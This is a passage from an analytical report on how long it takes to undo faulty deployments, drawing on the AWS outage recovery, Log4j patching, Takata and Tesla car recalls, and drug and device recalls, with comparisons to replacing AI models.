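| 14:20 | AWS's official end of the incident | 872 |
| 21 October, 04:05 | The last Redshift databases are available | 1,697 |

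Most of the delay after 02:25 came from EC2, which rents out virtual servers. Virtual servers already running were unaffected, but customers could not start new ones. EC2's management system has to check in with each physical machine every few minutes to keep what AWS calls a lease on it, and it cannot put a new virtual server on a machine without a lease. The check-ins relied on DynamoDB, so by 02:25 leases had been expiring for over two and a half hours.

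When DynamoDB came back, the management system tried to renew all the leases. There were so many that attempts timed out before they finished, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue, so the system was running at full capacity but making no progress. Engineers had no established procedure for this and had to try several remedies cautiously, so they didn't begin the one that worked until 109 minutes after DynamoDB came back. They held back new requests and restarted selected management servers to empty their queues, and all the leases were back 74 minutes later.

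That released the next backlog, hours of delayed updates to the network settings that each new virtual server needs. Servers launched without a working connection, and AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, put some of them into service too early. Automatic health checks then repeatedly removed and returned servers, including some that were healthy. At 09:36 engineers turned off an automatic failover that was taking working capacity out of service.

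As a result, some services recovered twice. The service that issues temporary security credentials recovered at 01:19 but had errors again from 08:31 to 09:59. Lambda, which runs customers' programs on demand, had cleared its first backlogs by 06:00 but had problems again an hour later. The number of unreversed dependents can therefore rise again after falling, and a reversal time measured only to the first recovery will be too short.

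The longest delay affected some databases in Redshift, a data-analysis service. Their credentials expired during the outage, so Redshift's automation tried to replace the machines they ran on. EC2 could not supply replacements, and the databases were stuck partway through the change. Replacements started to arrive at 14:46, after the official end of the incident, and AWS needed another 13 hours to finish.

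### Making rollbacks safe

Software engineers can avoid Knight's problem by splitting a change into two releases. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* gives the example of a service switching its stored data from XML to JSON. The first release lets every server read both formats but still writes XML. Operators deploy the second release, which writes JSON, only after the first is on every server. If the second fails, they can go back to the first, which can read the JSON already written, but going back to the original software would still be dangerous because it can't.

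For Knight, this would have meant removing Power Peg from all eight servers and checking that it was gone before accepting orders with the flag, though using a new flag would have been even simpler.

A rollback can go smoothly when the earlier version does fit. In February 2026 a configuration change overloaded the safety filter that supports all of Google's Gemini AI models, and customers' requests failed. Google Cloud (2026) reports that an automatic alert reached engineers after 17 minutes. They restored the previous configuration and added capacity, and service was back to normal 101 minutes after the alert. The rollback returned users to settings that had worked earlier the same day, which is much easier than replacing a model.

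### Gradual release and feature switches

Gradual release limits the damage from a fault but does not make one less likely, as the Amazon engineer Brooker (2022) points out. Knight, Google and CrowdStrike all released their code gradually, but this did not help, because in each case the input that triggered the fault arrived later and reached everything at once. Google has since promised to release global data gradually too, which means accepting that regions will briefly hold different values for a customer's quota.

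A feature flag lets engineers install code without turning it on. Google's red button could only turn the new check off everywhere after it had failed. With a feature flag, the check would have been off at first, and engineers could have turned it on region by region, starting with internal projects. Google believes this would have exposed the fault in testing.

Google also plans to make Service Control "fail open", so that requests go through if a check breaks. This is sensible for quotas, where the worst result is that some customers use more than their share for an hour. Failing open would be a bad choice for an AI model's safety filter, because users would get unfiltered answers, so the operator may have to accept an outage instead.

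### Restarting and clearing the backlog

The standard protection against restart overload is randomised exponential backoff. A program whose request fails waits before trying again, doubles the wait after each failure, and adds a random amount so that thousands of programs don't all retry at the same moment. Service Control had no suitable version in June 2025. AWS plans to fix the problem in EC2 by slowing incoming work according to the length of the queue.

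Engineers can also hold traffic back. After a power cut at a London data centre on 20 October 2026, Google Cloud had power in the data halls again within 80 minutes of servers going down, but waited more than three hours before readmitting traffic, largely so that storage devices could recover without losing data. Within another hour and a half, 99.5 per cent of virtual machines were healthy. A substitute can be overloaded too. In the same outage, many customers' programs switched automatically to neighbouring data centres, which ran short of capacity and began to fail requests.

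Engineers need to practice recovery procedures because they seldom use them, and Google warns that code nobody runs often doesn't work. After its outage, AWS began building tests of how EC2's management system recovers. A rehearsal might have saved much of the 109 minutes that engineers spent finding a remedy, though it would have done little to reduce the backlogs that followed.

How long a backlog lasts depends mainly on spare capacity. If jobs arrive at a rate *a*, the service can process them at a rate *c*, and it stops for a time *D*, then clearing the backlog takes

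*aD* / (*c* − *a*).

If a service that receives 100 jobs an hour stops for three hours, it restarts with 300 jobs waiting. If it can process 125 jobs an hour, it can clear only 25 of the waiting jobs an hour on top of its new work, so it needs 12 hours to catch up. With a capacity of 200 it would need three hours, and with 110 it would need 30. Operators can shorten this by adding capacity or dropping work that nobody wants any more, such as a web search that the user has already repeated. AWS postponed some of Lambda's background jobs so that requests from people waiting for an answer could go first.

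In both cloud outages, the last product took about 11 times as long to recover as the root fault took to repair, measured from the start of the outage (453 minutes against 40 at Google, 1,697 against 157 at AWS). The close match is probably a coincidence. For CrowdStrike, the equivalent ratio was about 200 by the time 99 per cent of sensors were online, so central control seems to greatly shorten the recovery that follows the root repair. But Google and AWS counted a product as recovered when their own service worked normally, and neither published how many customers were still clearing their own backlogs.

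## Replacing a component inside other people's software: Log4j

Log4j is a component that other developers had built into thousands of products. When a dangerous flaw in it became public in December 2021, nobody had a list of those products, whereas Google and AWS owned the servers they had to repair and knew where each one was. Log4j's maintainers released a corrected version one day later, but about 13 per cent of the copies downloaded in 2025 were still vulnerable.

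### The flaw and its correction

Log4j is free software that keeps a log, or running record, of what a Java program does, so that developers don't have to write their own logging code. Volunteers maintain it with support from the non-profit Apache Software Foundation.

In 2013 the volunteers accepted a feature that let Log4j look up data on other computers while writing a log entry. The feature didn't properly check which computers it contacted. Programs often log text that outsiders send them, so an attacker could send text containing a lookup that pointed to their own server, and Log4j would fetch code from there and run it. The dates below come from the *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) by the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel that President Biden set up to study major cyber incidents.

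| Date | Event | Days from public disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2013 | The maintainers accept the faulty feature | |
| 24 November 2021 | An engineer at Alibaba reports the flaw privately | −15 |
| 5 December 2021 | The maintainers add a correction to the source code | −4 |
| 9 December 2021 | A Chinese security company posts about the flaw | 0 |
| 10 December 2021 | The maintainers release version 2.15.0 | 1 |
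| 14 December 2021 | A second flaw becomes public, corrected in 2.16.0 | 5 |
| 18 December 2021 | A third becomes public, corrected in 2.17.0 | 9 |
| 28 December 2021 | A fourth becomes public, corrected in 2.17.1 | 19 |

The flaw existed for more than eight years before it was reported, and the first fix came 16 days later. Organisations that updated promptly then had to update again up to three times in under three weeks.

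Five days after disclosure, the internet company Cloudflare saw attackers try to exploit the flaw 400 times a second. By July 2022 the Board had not learned of any significant attack on critical infrastructure, but it warned that many organisations did not record such attacks.

### Chains of dependence

Most developers whose programs contained Log4j had not chosen it. Suppose a hospital's booking program uses a package (a reusable bundle of code) to print reports. That package uses another to read spreadsheets, and the spreadsheet package uses Log4j. The booking program then depends on Log4j indirectly, and its developers may never have heard of it.

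Google (2021) examined every version of every package on Maven Central, the main public store of Java packages. On 16 December it counted 35,863 packages, more than 8 per cent of the total, with at least one version that depended on the affected Log4j code. Earlier security flaws had affected 2 per cent of packages on average. Only about 7,000 of the affected packages used Log4j directly. For over 80 per cent, Log4j was more than one level down in the chain of dependencies, and for a majority it was five levels down.

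Java packages usually name an exact version of each package they need. The spreadsheet package in the example therefore keeps using the old Log4j until its maintainers change the version number and publish a new release. The report package's maintainers then have to adopt the new spreadsheet package and publish their own release, which the booking program's developers have to adopt in turn.

If a package depends on Log4j five levels down, the four packages in between must each release an update in turn before it can release its own. If each of the five releases takes two weeks, the fix arrives after ten weeks. A maintainer who has lost interest can hold up every later release. If each maintainer has a 90 per cent chance of ever releasing an update, the chance that all five do so is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. These figures are invented to illustrate how each extra level adds delay and makes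 the fix less likely to arrive at all.

The booking program's developers can take a shortcut if they know that their program contains Log4j. Java's build tools use whichever version of a component appears earliest in the chain, so the developers can specify the corrected Log4j themselves and override the old one. The hospital bought a finished program, so it has to wait for them.

JavaScript developers more often accept any recent version of a package, so they get fixes the next time they build their programs. Google points out that this can bring in new problems just as quickly. Similarly, CrowdStrike's customers all received a faulty file at once.

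Within a week of disclosure, 4,620 packages, about 13 per cent of those affected, had a newer version without the flaw. Google put the share at 25 per cent three days later, on 19 December, but by then it had cut its count of affected packages to about 17,000, after learning that only one of the two Log4j packages it was tracking had the flaw. A quarter of 17,000 is roughly 4,300, no more than Google had counted before, so repairs had not doubled. Both percentages cover only the release of a corrected version, which users still had to install.

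Google in effect used a reference class to forecast how long the rest of the Log4j repair would take. Only 48 per cent of packages affected by earlier critical flaws had ever been fixed, so Google expected the repair to take years.

### Finding every copy

Apache could not tell people whether they were affected because, like most open-source projects, it doesn't know who uses its software. Each organisation had to search its own computers, and common scanning tools had trouble finding copies of Log4j inside other products. Organisations also had to ask suppliers about the software they had bought. On 13 December the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) started a public list of affected products, which outside researchers helped to fill in.

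A "software bill of materials", a list of the components in a program, should make this search easy. The Board spoke to groups representing organisations that already used such lists, and none reported having found Log4j with one. The lists described components inconsistently and lacked information about versions.

One US cabinet department reported spending 33,000 hours protecting its own networks from the flaw, or roughly 16 years of full-time work for one person. That total covers the whole response, so the search alone took less time.

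As a stopgap, organisations that could not update immediately blocked suspicious traffic, disconnected machines, or deleted the one file in Log4j that performed the lookups. Deleting the file works like the red button in Google's cloud, but somebody has to find each copy first.

Finding a component can take longer than replacing it when nobody holds a list of its users, because replacing a copy is usually a small job once somebody has found it. The Board found that organisations that already knew where they used Log4j responded best. Israel's national cyber agency, for example, combined scans with an existing database of equipment and reported closing the flaw relatively quickly. This evidence is only suggestive, because the Board did not time the search and the installation separately, and organisations with good inventories are probably also faster at installing updates.

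The Board called Log4j an "endemic vulnerability" and expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for "perhaps a decade or longer". The Board reached this forecast by judgement rather than calculation. It consulted nearly 80 organisations and individuals in 90 days and acknowledged that it had not reached some sectors, such as medical devices and home networking equipment. Those devices can be hard to update, so the forecast may be too short.

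### Downloads four years later

Sonatype, the company that runs Maven Central, tracks how many Log4j downloads are of vulnerable versions. In early 2022 the share was nearly half, according to ITPro's *Nearly half of all Log4j downloads remain critically vulnerable*. It had fallen to 13 per cent by late 2025, when Sonatype's *Log4j in 2025* (2025) counted about 300 million Log4j downloads so far that year, nearly 40 million of them vulnerable. Sonatype's *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain* (2026) later raised the vulnerable total to more than 42 million. Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk* (2025) reports that the share ranged from 8 to 29 per cent in the ten countries with the most developers.

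Download counts are a poor guide to the number of vulnerable systems. Automated build systems fetch the same packages repeatedly, and three cloud companies account for 86 per cent of downloads from Maven Central, so one neglected script could add many downloads. The counts also miss servers set up in 2021 and never rebuilt. Datadog's *State of DevSecOps* covers running services instead and reports that 59 per cent of Java services have at least one known exploitable vulnerability, but that figure isn't limited to Log4j.

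Sonatype, which sells tools for managing such components, says developers keep using flawed versions more out of habit than ignorance. They choose a version once and copy it into new projects for years. Sonatype also argues that AI coding assistants prolong the problem by suggesting old versions that were common in their training data. New programs can therefore acquire the flaw even as older ones are fixed. Fourteen per cent of the affected Log4j artifacts are no longer supported, so their maintainers will not release a fix.

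### Half-lives and the tail

Better curves exist for other flaws. CISA keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited, and the security company Qualys records when its customers repair them. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) uses more than a billion of these records, each tracking one flaw on one machine, from over 10,000 organisations between 2022 and 2025.

A half-life is the time in which organisations repair half of whatever is still unrepaired. If a share S₁ is unrepaired at the start of a period of length t, and S₂ at the end, the half-life is

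t × ln 2 / ln(S₁/S₂).

In 2025, 85.2 per cent of the vulnerable machines were unrepaired when CISA listed the flaw, and 63.0 per cent were still unrepaired a week later. The half-life for that week was 7 × 0.693 / ln(85.2/63.0), or about 16 days. The table gives the half-lives for later periods, calculated the same way.

| Days after listing | Unrepaired at start | Unrepaired at end | Half-life |
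|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 85.2% | 63.0% | 16 days |
| 7 to 21 | 63.0% | 33.1% | 15 days |
| 21 to 90 | 33.1% | 11.9% | 47 days |

A constant half-life of about 15.5 days fits the first three weeks well. If repairs had continued at that rate, 1.5 per cent of machines would have been unrepaired on day 90, but the actual share was nearly eight times that.

Of the machines unrepaired at listing, organisations had repaired half by about day 16 but fewer than 90 per cent by day 90, so T90 was more than five and a half times T50. With a constant half-life, T90 would be 3.3 times T50, and T99 would be 6.6 times T50.

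Half-lives lengthen over time because the machines that are easy to repair are repaired first. Suppose 900 of 1,000 machines have a half-life of 10 days, and the other 100, which belong to less attentive owners, have a half-life of 200 days. About 203 machines are unrepaired after 30 days, 95 after 60 days and 75 after 90 days. The half-life of the whole group is 13 days in the first month and 87 days in the third, even though neither set of owners has slowed down. If some machines are never repaired, the number of unrepaired machines levels off above zero, and no half-life can describe the decline.

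Repair times for Spring4Shell, a 2022 flaw in another widely used Java component, had an especially long tail. Qualys found that repairs took 266 days on average, 5.4 times the median, which implies a median of about 49 days.

Published median repair times can differ a lot because they measure different things. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* gives a median of 43 days to fully resolve a flaw from CISA's catalogue, up from 32 the year before. Organisations fully repaired only 26 per cent of these flaws in 2025, down from 38 per cent. CyberScoop reports that the study covered more than 13,000 organisations. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026), which uses records that Qualys supplied to Verizon, gives a median of 9 days from detection to repair on a single machine. Verizon's 43 days apparently run until an organisation has repaired every copy.

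The 9-day median probably omits the slowest cases, because a flaw that nobody has repaired has no repair time. Abbasi reports that 35 per cent of cases were still open after 28 days, but in the table above the share had already fallen to 33.1 per cent after 21 days. The two sets of figures can't be on the same curve, so they should not be combined.

Heavier workloads probably explain much of the slowdown. Verizon found that the median organisation had 50 per cent more of these flaws to repair than a year earlier. An emergency repair also takes staff away from other repairs. Several organisations told the Board that this happened with Log4j.

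The half-life formula gives a half-life of roughly 1.8 years for the vulnerable share of Log4j downloads, which fell from about 50 per cent in early 2022 to 13 per cent in mid-2025. At that pace the share would reach 1 per cent in about 2032, ten years after the Board predicted "a decade or longer". But this estimate relies on two measurements of downloads, and 2032 is too early if the half-life lengthens, as it did in Qualys's data.

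### How far AI models resemble Log4j

Like Log4j, an AI model can be several suppliers away from the people who use it. A hospital might buy a note-taking program from one firm, which rents its language features from a second. The second firm sends the text to a third firm's model. The third firm knows only the second, and the hospital may not know which model it relies on. The resemblance to Log4j is closest when users have downloaded the model's files, because the supplier can't change or delete those copies. Users may also have fine-tuned a copy (trained it further on their own data) and renamed it.

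Hosted models are easier to trace. Vulnerable copies of Log4j kept working, so their owners had little reason to notice them. When a supplier switches off a hosted model, every product that relies on it fails unless it has a fallback, however many firms are between the supplier and the product. The owners of those products learn from the failure that they depended on the model, even if nobody has a list of dependents.

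Replacing an AI model is likely to be harder than replacing Log4j was. The corrected version of Log4j did the same job as the old one, and developers could usually install it without rewriting their own programs. With a new AI model, each firm in the chain has to test its product again, and anyone who fine-tuned the old model has to fine-tune the new one.

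## Car recalls: ordinary campaigns, Takata airbags and repairs over the air

Carmakers know far more about where their products are than Log4j's maintainers did. American states register vehicles and their owners, so a carmaker can find out whom to contact, and the repair is free. Yet about 40 per cent of recalled cars remain unrepaired fifteen months after a repair becomes available. The owner has to bring the car in, and many never do. Owners can usually keep driving a recalled car, so the repair is easier to put off than replacing a withdrawn medicine, which a patient must do at once.

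### How an American recall works

A recall begins when a carmaker decides that its vehicles have a safety defect or break a federal safety standard. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American regulator, can also make that decision. NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) lists what the maker must then do:

1. The maker files a report with NHTSA that identifies the vehicles, describes the defect and explains how it plans to repair them.
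2. Within 60 days of filing, it writes to the owners by first-class mail. If the repair isn't ready, it has to write again when it is.
3. It provides the repair free, normally through its dealers.
4. It reports the number of repaired vehicles every quarter for two years, then once a year for three years.

In *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026), NHTSA notes that it can order a maker to send more letters but cannot force owners to have their cars repaired. Dealers are not allowed to sell a new car with an unrepaired recall, but they can sell a used one.

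NHTSA calculates the completion rate as

vehicles repaired / (vehicles recalled − vehicles exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unavailable).

The completion rate of a recall leaves out scrapped cars. If a maker recalls 1,000 cars, and dealers repair 540 while owners scrap 100, the rate is 540/900, or 60 per cent. Cars that a dealer inspects and finds sound count as repaired. The makers supply all these numbers, and NHTSA cannot check them.

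NHTSA usually compares recalls at their fifth quarterly report, counting quarters from when the repair becomes available. Reversal time starts earlier, at the decision to recall. For most recalls the repair is available less than 60 days after that decision, but for a few it took nearly 500 days. If owners wait a year for parts, the fifth quarterly report comes more than two years after the decision.

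### The ordinary completion rate

Major makers had repaired 60 per cent of the vehicles they recalled between 2014 and 2018 by the fifth quarter of the recall, according to NHTSA's *Report to Congress on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2021). The 2025 update, which covers recalls from 2010 to 2022, gives 61 per cent. The lowest rate was 52 per cent, for 2015, and the highest was 69 per cent, for 2022. In 2026 NHTSA gave an average of 65.8 per cent for vehicle recalls begun between 2012 and 2022, but that average covers a different set of recalls, so the higher figure isn't evidence of a sudden improvement.

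Recalled cars as a whole therefore reach T50 within about fifteen months of the repair becoming available. They may never reach T90, because recalls of older cars typically level off at around 60 per cent.

Completion rates in NHTSA's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates* for 2025 range from 0 to 100 per cent for recalls that had reached their eighth quarterly report. The largest recall covered 1.28 million Ford vehicles, and Ford had repaired 39.2 per cent of them after two years of reports.

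### Which cars stay unrepaired

Vehicle age is the best-documented reason for a low completion rate. This table shows NHTSA's figures for the 2014 to 2018 recalls, grouped by the oldest vehicle in each recall.

| Age of oldest vehicle | Repaired by the fifth quarter |
|---|---|
| 0 to 3 years | 79% |
| 4 to 9 years | 62% |
| 10 years or more | 45% |

The 2025 report gives completion rates of 84 per cent for the newest cars, 34 per cent for cars aged four to nine and 63 per cent for those aged ten or more. NHTSA has probably swapped the last two figures, because the report describes the rates as falling with age.

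Owners of new cars go back to the dealer for servicing under warranty, and the dealer has their address. Older cars change hands, and their owners tend to use independent garages. When Toyota recalled the 2013 Camry in the year it came out, 88 per cent of owners got the repair, compared with 37 per cent for 2003 Camrys recalled that same year.

NHTSA also estimated the effect of age with a statistical model. The model uses odds, meaning the number of repaired cars for each unrepaired one, so a completion rate of 80 per cent corresponds to odds of 4. NHTSA states that each extra year of age cuts the odds by 23 per cent. However, the model's coefficient for age is −0.23, which implies a cut of 1 − e^(−0.23), or about 21 per cent, so NHTSA seems to have read the coefficient as a percentage. With the coefficient as published, making the cars in that recall five years older changes the odds to

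4 × e^(−0.23 × 5) = 1.27,

which is a completion rate of 56 per cent. NHTSA cannot tell how much of this is due to the car's age and how much to the circumstances of people who own old cars.

Recalls also fix fewer cars when the repair is late. Makers fixed roughly 80 per cent of the vehicles when they had a repair ready within 60 days, but only roughly 50 per cent when owners had to wait a year or more. Some owners presumably ask for the repair, hear that there are no parts, and don't ask again. But some of the recalls with the longest waits were of old cars, so the difference probably overstates the effect of the delay alone.

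The size of a recall seems to matter less to its completion than age, maker and the wait for a repair. NHTSA tested thirteen possible factors, including the number of vehicles, and kept those three because they best predicted completion. It still watches recalls of more than 150,000 light vehicles more closely than others. A huge recall may be slow because parts run out, and the wait for a repair would then already account for most of the effect of size.

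For recalls from 2018 to 2022, Subaru repaired over 80 per cent of the vehicles it recalled and BMW 49 per cent. NHTSA warns against concluding that one maker did better than another, because they recalled cars of different ages for different faults, and some waited longer for parts. Mercedes-Benz repaired only 12 per cent of vehicles in its Takata airbag recalls but 70 per cent in its other recalls, so its average depends heavily on what share of its recalled vehicles were in the Takata recalls.

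Many owners never get the recall letter. In older recalls, up to 30 per cent of the unrepaired vehicles change owner or address each year. One maker found that around 45 per cent of owners with an outstanding recall might not be receiving its notices. So even a maker with a register of every car has trouble finding the owners, much as the difficulty of finding vulnerable copies delayed the Log4j repair, and the problem gets worse the longer the recall goes on.

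### Takata

The largest recall in American history was of airbag inflators made by Takata, a Japanese supplier to nineteen of the affected carmakers. An inflator is a metal canister of propellant, in Takata's case ammonium nitrate, which burns in a crash and fills the airbag with gas. John Buretta was the independent monitor of the recalls under an agreement between Takata and NHTSA. His *Update on the State of the Takata Airbag Recalls* (2018) explains that years of heat and humidity make ammonium nitrate propellant more porous and volatile. A degraded inflator can explode and throw metal fragments at the people in the car. By the end of 2020 the inflators had killed 18 people in the United States and may have injured more than 400.

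Takata inflators become more dangerous as they age, and older cars are also the hardest to get repaired. The cars that are repaired last, or never, therefore account for a disproportionate share of the harm.

At first there were far too few replacement inflators. In November 2015 NHTSA took over the scheduling, and it later divided the vehicles into 12 groups by risk so that scarce parts went to the most dangerous cars. The groups depended on the inflator's age, its position on the driver's or passenger's side, and the local climate. Florida, Texas and Hawaii were in the hottest and most humid zone, and Maine and Minnesota were in the safest. Makers had until March 2020 to start repairing the eleventh group and until September 2020 to start on the twelfth.

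Some of the early replacements were new Takata inflators that also used ammonium nitrate, so the owners later had to come back for another repair. Installing them was still a reasonable interim measure, since the propellant takes years to degrade.

| Date | Inflators repaired so far | Inflators still unrepaired |
|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | About 26 million | 16.7 million |
| January 2020 | Over 36 million | 15.9 million |
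| January 2021 | About 41 million | 17 million |

The 2018 total follows from Buretta's statement that the past year's 7.2 million repairs were 28 per cent of all repairs so far. The figures for January 2020 come from that month's *Update on the State of the Takata Airbag Recalls* (Buretta, 2020). NHTSA's *State of Takata Air Bag Recalls* (2021) reports nearly 5 million more repairs during 2020 and gives the number still outstanding.

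Carmakers repaired about 15 million inflators between the first and last rows of the table, but the number outstanding hardly changed because the recall kept growing. It expanded by almost 10 million inflators in January 2019, and NHTSA added about 6 million General Motors vehicles in November 2020. Repairs can therefore proceed quickly for years without bringing a reversal closer to completion, if investigators keep finding more products with the same fault.

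By NHTSA's count for January 2021, about 50 million of 67 million inflators, or 75 per cent, had been "repaired or are otherwise accounted for". Repairs alone come to about 41 million, or 61 per cent. The other 9 million or so were in cars that had been scrapped, exported or stolen, or that makers had given up trying to reach. Scrapping a car ends the danger from its airbag, but an exported car's airbag is still dangerous in another country.

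### What sped up the Takata repairs

At first most carmakers did little more than the law required. They wrote to the registered owner every three to six months, usually in English, and some played down the risk. In the December *Update on the State of the Takata Airbag Recalls*, Buretta (2020) credits the later progress to a combination of methods. By December 2020 carmakers had completed 79 per cent of the work in the first ten risk groups, while most other recalls of cars that old don't reach 60 per cent.

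Makers first had to find each car's current owner. When Buretta's team knocked on doors in Houston and South Florida, it found that the registration records were wrong for nearly half of the older vehicles it was looking for. In four-fifths of those cases the car had been sold, and in the rest the owner had moved. Makers began buying newer addresses from insurers, garages and parts shops. In the three highest-risk groups, makers that did this thoroughly had completion rates 23 percentage points higher than the others, though they may also have tried harder in other ways.

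In the first trial of the visits, in Houston in late 2016, 85 per cent of the owners the team spoke to booked a repair. That figure counts bookings rather than completed repairs, and it leaves out everybody who wasn't at home or no longer had the car. Visits are expensive, so makers have mostly saved them for the last 15 per cent or so of a recall.

One carmaker that sent people to owners' homes also asked why the owners had not had the repair done. Twenty-nine per cent had not understood that it was urgent, 28 per cent did not use dealers, 14 per cent could not manage without the car, and 29 per cent said the car no longer ran. Cars that no longer run still count as unrepaired, so the completion rate can overstate the remaining danger.

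Mobile repair, in which a technician comes to the owner, removes most of the inconvenience. Where visiting teams could offer it, mobile repair accounted for three-quarters of the repairs that followed. One maker ran two trials of home visits, and the completion rate was 11 percentage points higher in the trial that offered mobile repair. But by January 2020 mobile repair still made up less than 0.4 per cent of all Takata repairs nationwide. It was available only in some areas, and demand there exceeded supply.

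Owners responded more often to recall letters that came from somebody other than the carmaker. They often mistook the maker's letters for advertising or a scam. After state motor vehicle departments sent letters under their own logos, the number of repairs rose by 219 per cent on average. Such large percentage increases can still mean few responses, because so few people respond to an ordinary letter. One maker increased responses by 540 per cent by having local dealers send its postcards, but the response rate was still no more than about 3 per cent.

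Repairs were much more common when owners learned of the recall while someone was already looking at the car. Buretta reports that when owners learned of a recall at a compulsory emissions test, nearly 54 per cent of the vehicles were repaired. At one auction house that worked with a maker, about 90 per cent of the cars with outstanding recalls were repaired, and no owner had to give up a car for the day. These trials used selected partners and were not randomised, but the gap between 3 per cent and 54 per cent is too large for selection to explain easily.

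Australia achieved the highest completion rate, 99.9 per cent, which NHTSA credits to the country's temporary refusal to register cars with unrepaired Takata airbags. Germany can also withdraw a car's registration if its owner ignores a recall. NHTSA has reservations about such a rule in the United States because it would hurt poorer households most, since they own more of the old cars and may have no other way to get to work. Warning owners not to drive can also help. One group of Takata vehicles under such a warning reached 87 per cent completion in seven quarters.

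### Repairs over the air

A carmaker can repair some software faults by sending an update to the car over Wi-Fi or a mobile network. The owner doesn't have to visit a dealer, and the maker can't run out of copies. This only works when the fault is in software or software can compensate for it, so an update could not have fixed the Takata airbags, whose inflators had to be physically replaced.

NHTSA's 2025 list includes twelve Tesla recalls. Tesla repaired the five largest over the air, including one of 1.1 million cars whose windows could trap a finger while closing. That recall was 99.3 per cent complete by its eighth quarterly report. The five covered 1.87 million vehicles and had a combined completion rate of 98.6 per cent. The other seven, mostly physical repairs, covered about 21,000 vehicles and had a combined completion rate of 84.9 per cent.

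NHTSA warns against comparing recalls in this list because parts shortages and delays affect some more than others. Comparing Tesla's over-the-air recalls with its physical ones is still useful, since avoiding parts shortages is one of the benefits of over-the-air repair. It also avoids much of the distortion that differences in the cars' ages would cause in a comparison with Ford's 39.2 per cent. Tesla's physical recalls were fairly ordinary, with about 85 per cent of cars repaired, compared with about 87 per cent for new cars of any make. Sending the repair over the air seems to have cut the unrepaired share from about 15 per cent to 1.4 per cent.

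The list gives only one figure per recall, taken after two years, so it can't show whether Tesla updated 90 per cent of the cars in days or months. But a small share of cars remained without the update even though owners had almost nothing to do. One of the five recalls covered 363,000 cars with Full Self-Driving Beta, software that steers and brakes while the driver supervises. After two years, 3.5 per cent of them, or nearly 13,000, still lacked the update. Some may have been off the road or out of network range.

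A completion rate also counts cars whose repair may not work. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars because Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, did too little to make drivers keep watching the road. An over-the-air update added more prominent warnings and further checks on the driver's attention. After crashes involving cars with the update, NHTSA opened an inquiry in April 2024 into whether the update was enough. It was also concerned that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse it.

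The crashes are a good reason not to assume that a repair has worked once it is installed, although opening an inquiry doesn't establish that the repair failed, and some crashes would have happened even with a perfect one. A new, well-designed inflator removes the danger whatever the driver does, whereas the Autopilot update had to change how drivers behave.

An AI developer that corrects a hosted model would be in a similar position to Tesla. It could give every customer the corrected version almost immediately, without waiting for them to act. But it might have to observe the model in use for months to learn whether the correction had removed the fault, and if it hadn't, the developer would have to start the reversal again.

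## Drug recalls and withdrawals: rofecoxib and valsartan

A patient who stops taking a medicine may need a replacement within days, unlike the owner of a recalled car. How hard it is to find one depends on what the medicine does and what else pharmacies have in stock. On 30 September 2004 the American drug company Merck withdrew its painkiller rofecoxib worldwide, and doctors had plenty of other painkillers to prescribe. In July 2018 drug companies began to recall valsartan, which treats high blood pressure and heart failure, because some tablets contained a probable carcinogen. Going without valsartan can be dangerous, so the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told patients to keep taking the recalled tablets until they had a replacement.

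### Recalling a batch and withdrawing a drug

A company recalls a batch of a drug when something went wrong in making or packing it. Other batches stay on sale, so patients can take the same drug from another batch or maker. A company withdraws a drug when the drug itself causes harm, and every patient then needs a different treatment. According to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib*, companies eventually withdraw about 4 per cent of new drugs because of serious side effects that trials before approval missed.

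Official American terms don't follow this distinction. In the FDA's *Regulatory Procedures Manual*, a recall means removing or correcting a product that breaks the law badly enough to justify legal action. A "market withdrawal" is for a minor violation or for no violation, as in routine stock rotation, so the term does not mean that a drug has permanently left the market.

FDA's *Recalls Background and Definitions* sorts recalls into three classes by danger.

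| Class | Likely effect of using the product |
|---|---|
| I | A reasonable probability of serious harm or death |
| II | Temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm |
| III | Harm is unlikely |

The company also needs a recall strategy. The eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, lists the parts of that strategy, including depth, which is how far down the supply chain the recall goes. A recall to the wholesale level collects stock only from warehouses, so it can succeed completely while patients go on taking the tablets. A recall to the retail level also clears pharmacy shelves, and one to the consumer level asks patients to return what they have at home.

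The company has to check that everyone down to the chosen depth of the supply chain received the notice and acted on it. Sometimes it can't, because a shop that sells for cash has no list of its customers or a wholesaler won't reveal whom it supplied. Log4j's maintainers also couldn't check that everyone using the software had received their notice and acted on it.

The last step is termination. According to the FDA's *Drug Recalls*, the agency terminates a recall when it decides that the company has made all reasonable efforts to remove or correct the product and has dealt properly with what it recovered. The company does not have to reach a particular completion rate.

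### How long recalls last on paper

*The continuing challenge of drug recalls* (Ghijs, Wynendaele and De Spiegeleer, 2024) analyses the FDA's records for 2012 to 2023. Companies began about 330 drug recalls a year, and a recall took 1.3 years on average from start to termination. Impurities and contaminants caused 37 per cent of recalls, and 14 per cent of recalls were Class I. The average may be longer than a typical recall, since a few very long ones would raise it. It may also be too low, because it leaves out recalls that are still open.

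Medical device recalls go through the same stages, and their records show how long the stages take. *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), covers 3,934 recalls begun between October 2019 and September 2024. The FDA had terminated 1,408 of them. The table gives average times for those 1,408 recalls in business days (a year has about 250). The last column is the difference between the other two.

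| Class | Start to termination | Manufacturer's completion to termination | Start to manufacturer's completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 632 | 263 | 369 |
| II | 479 | 269 | 210 |
| III | 396 | 248 | 148 |

A recall counts as complete when the manufacturer has recovered every device it could reasonably expect to recover, or has finished its corrections. For Class II recalls, which made up 88 per cent of device recalls, more than half of the recorded duration came after completion. FDA staff are supposed to terminate a recall within three months of completion, but they missed that target in 74 per cent of cases, up from 51 per cent in 2005 to 2009. Officials told GAO that they were short of staff and had put termination on the "back burner".

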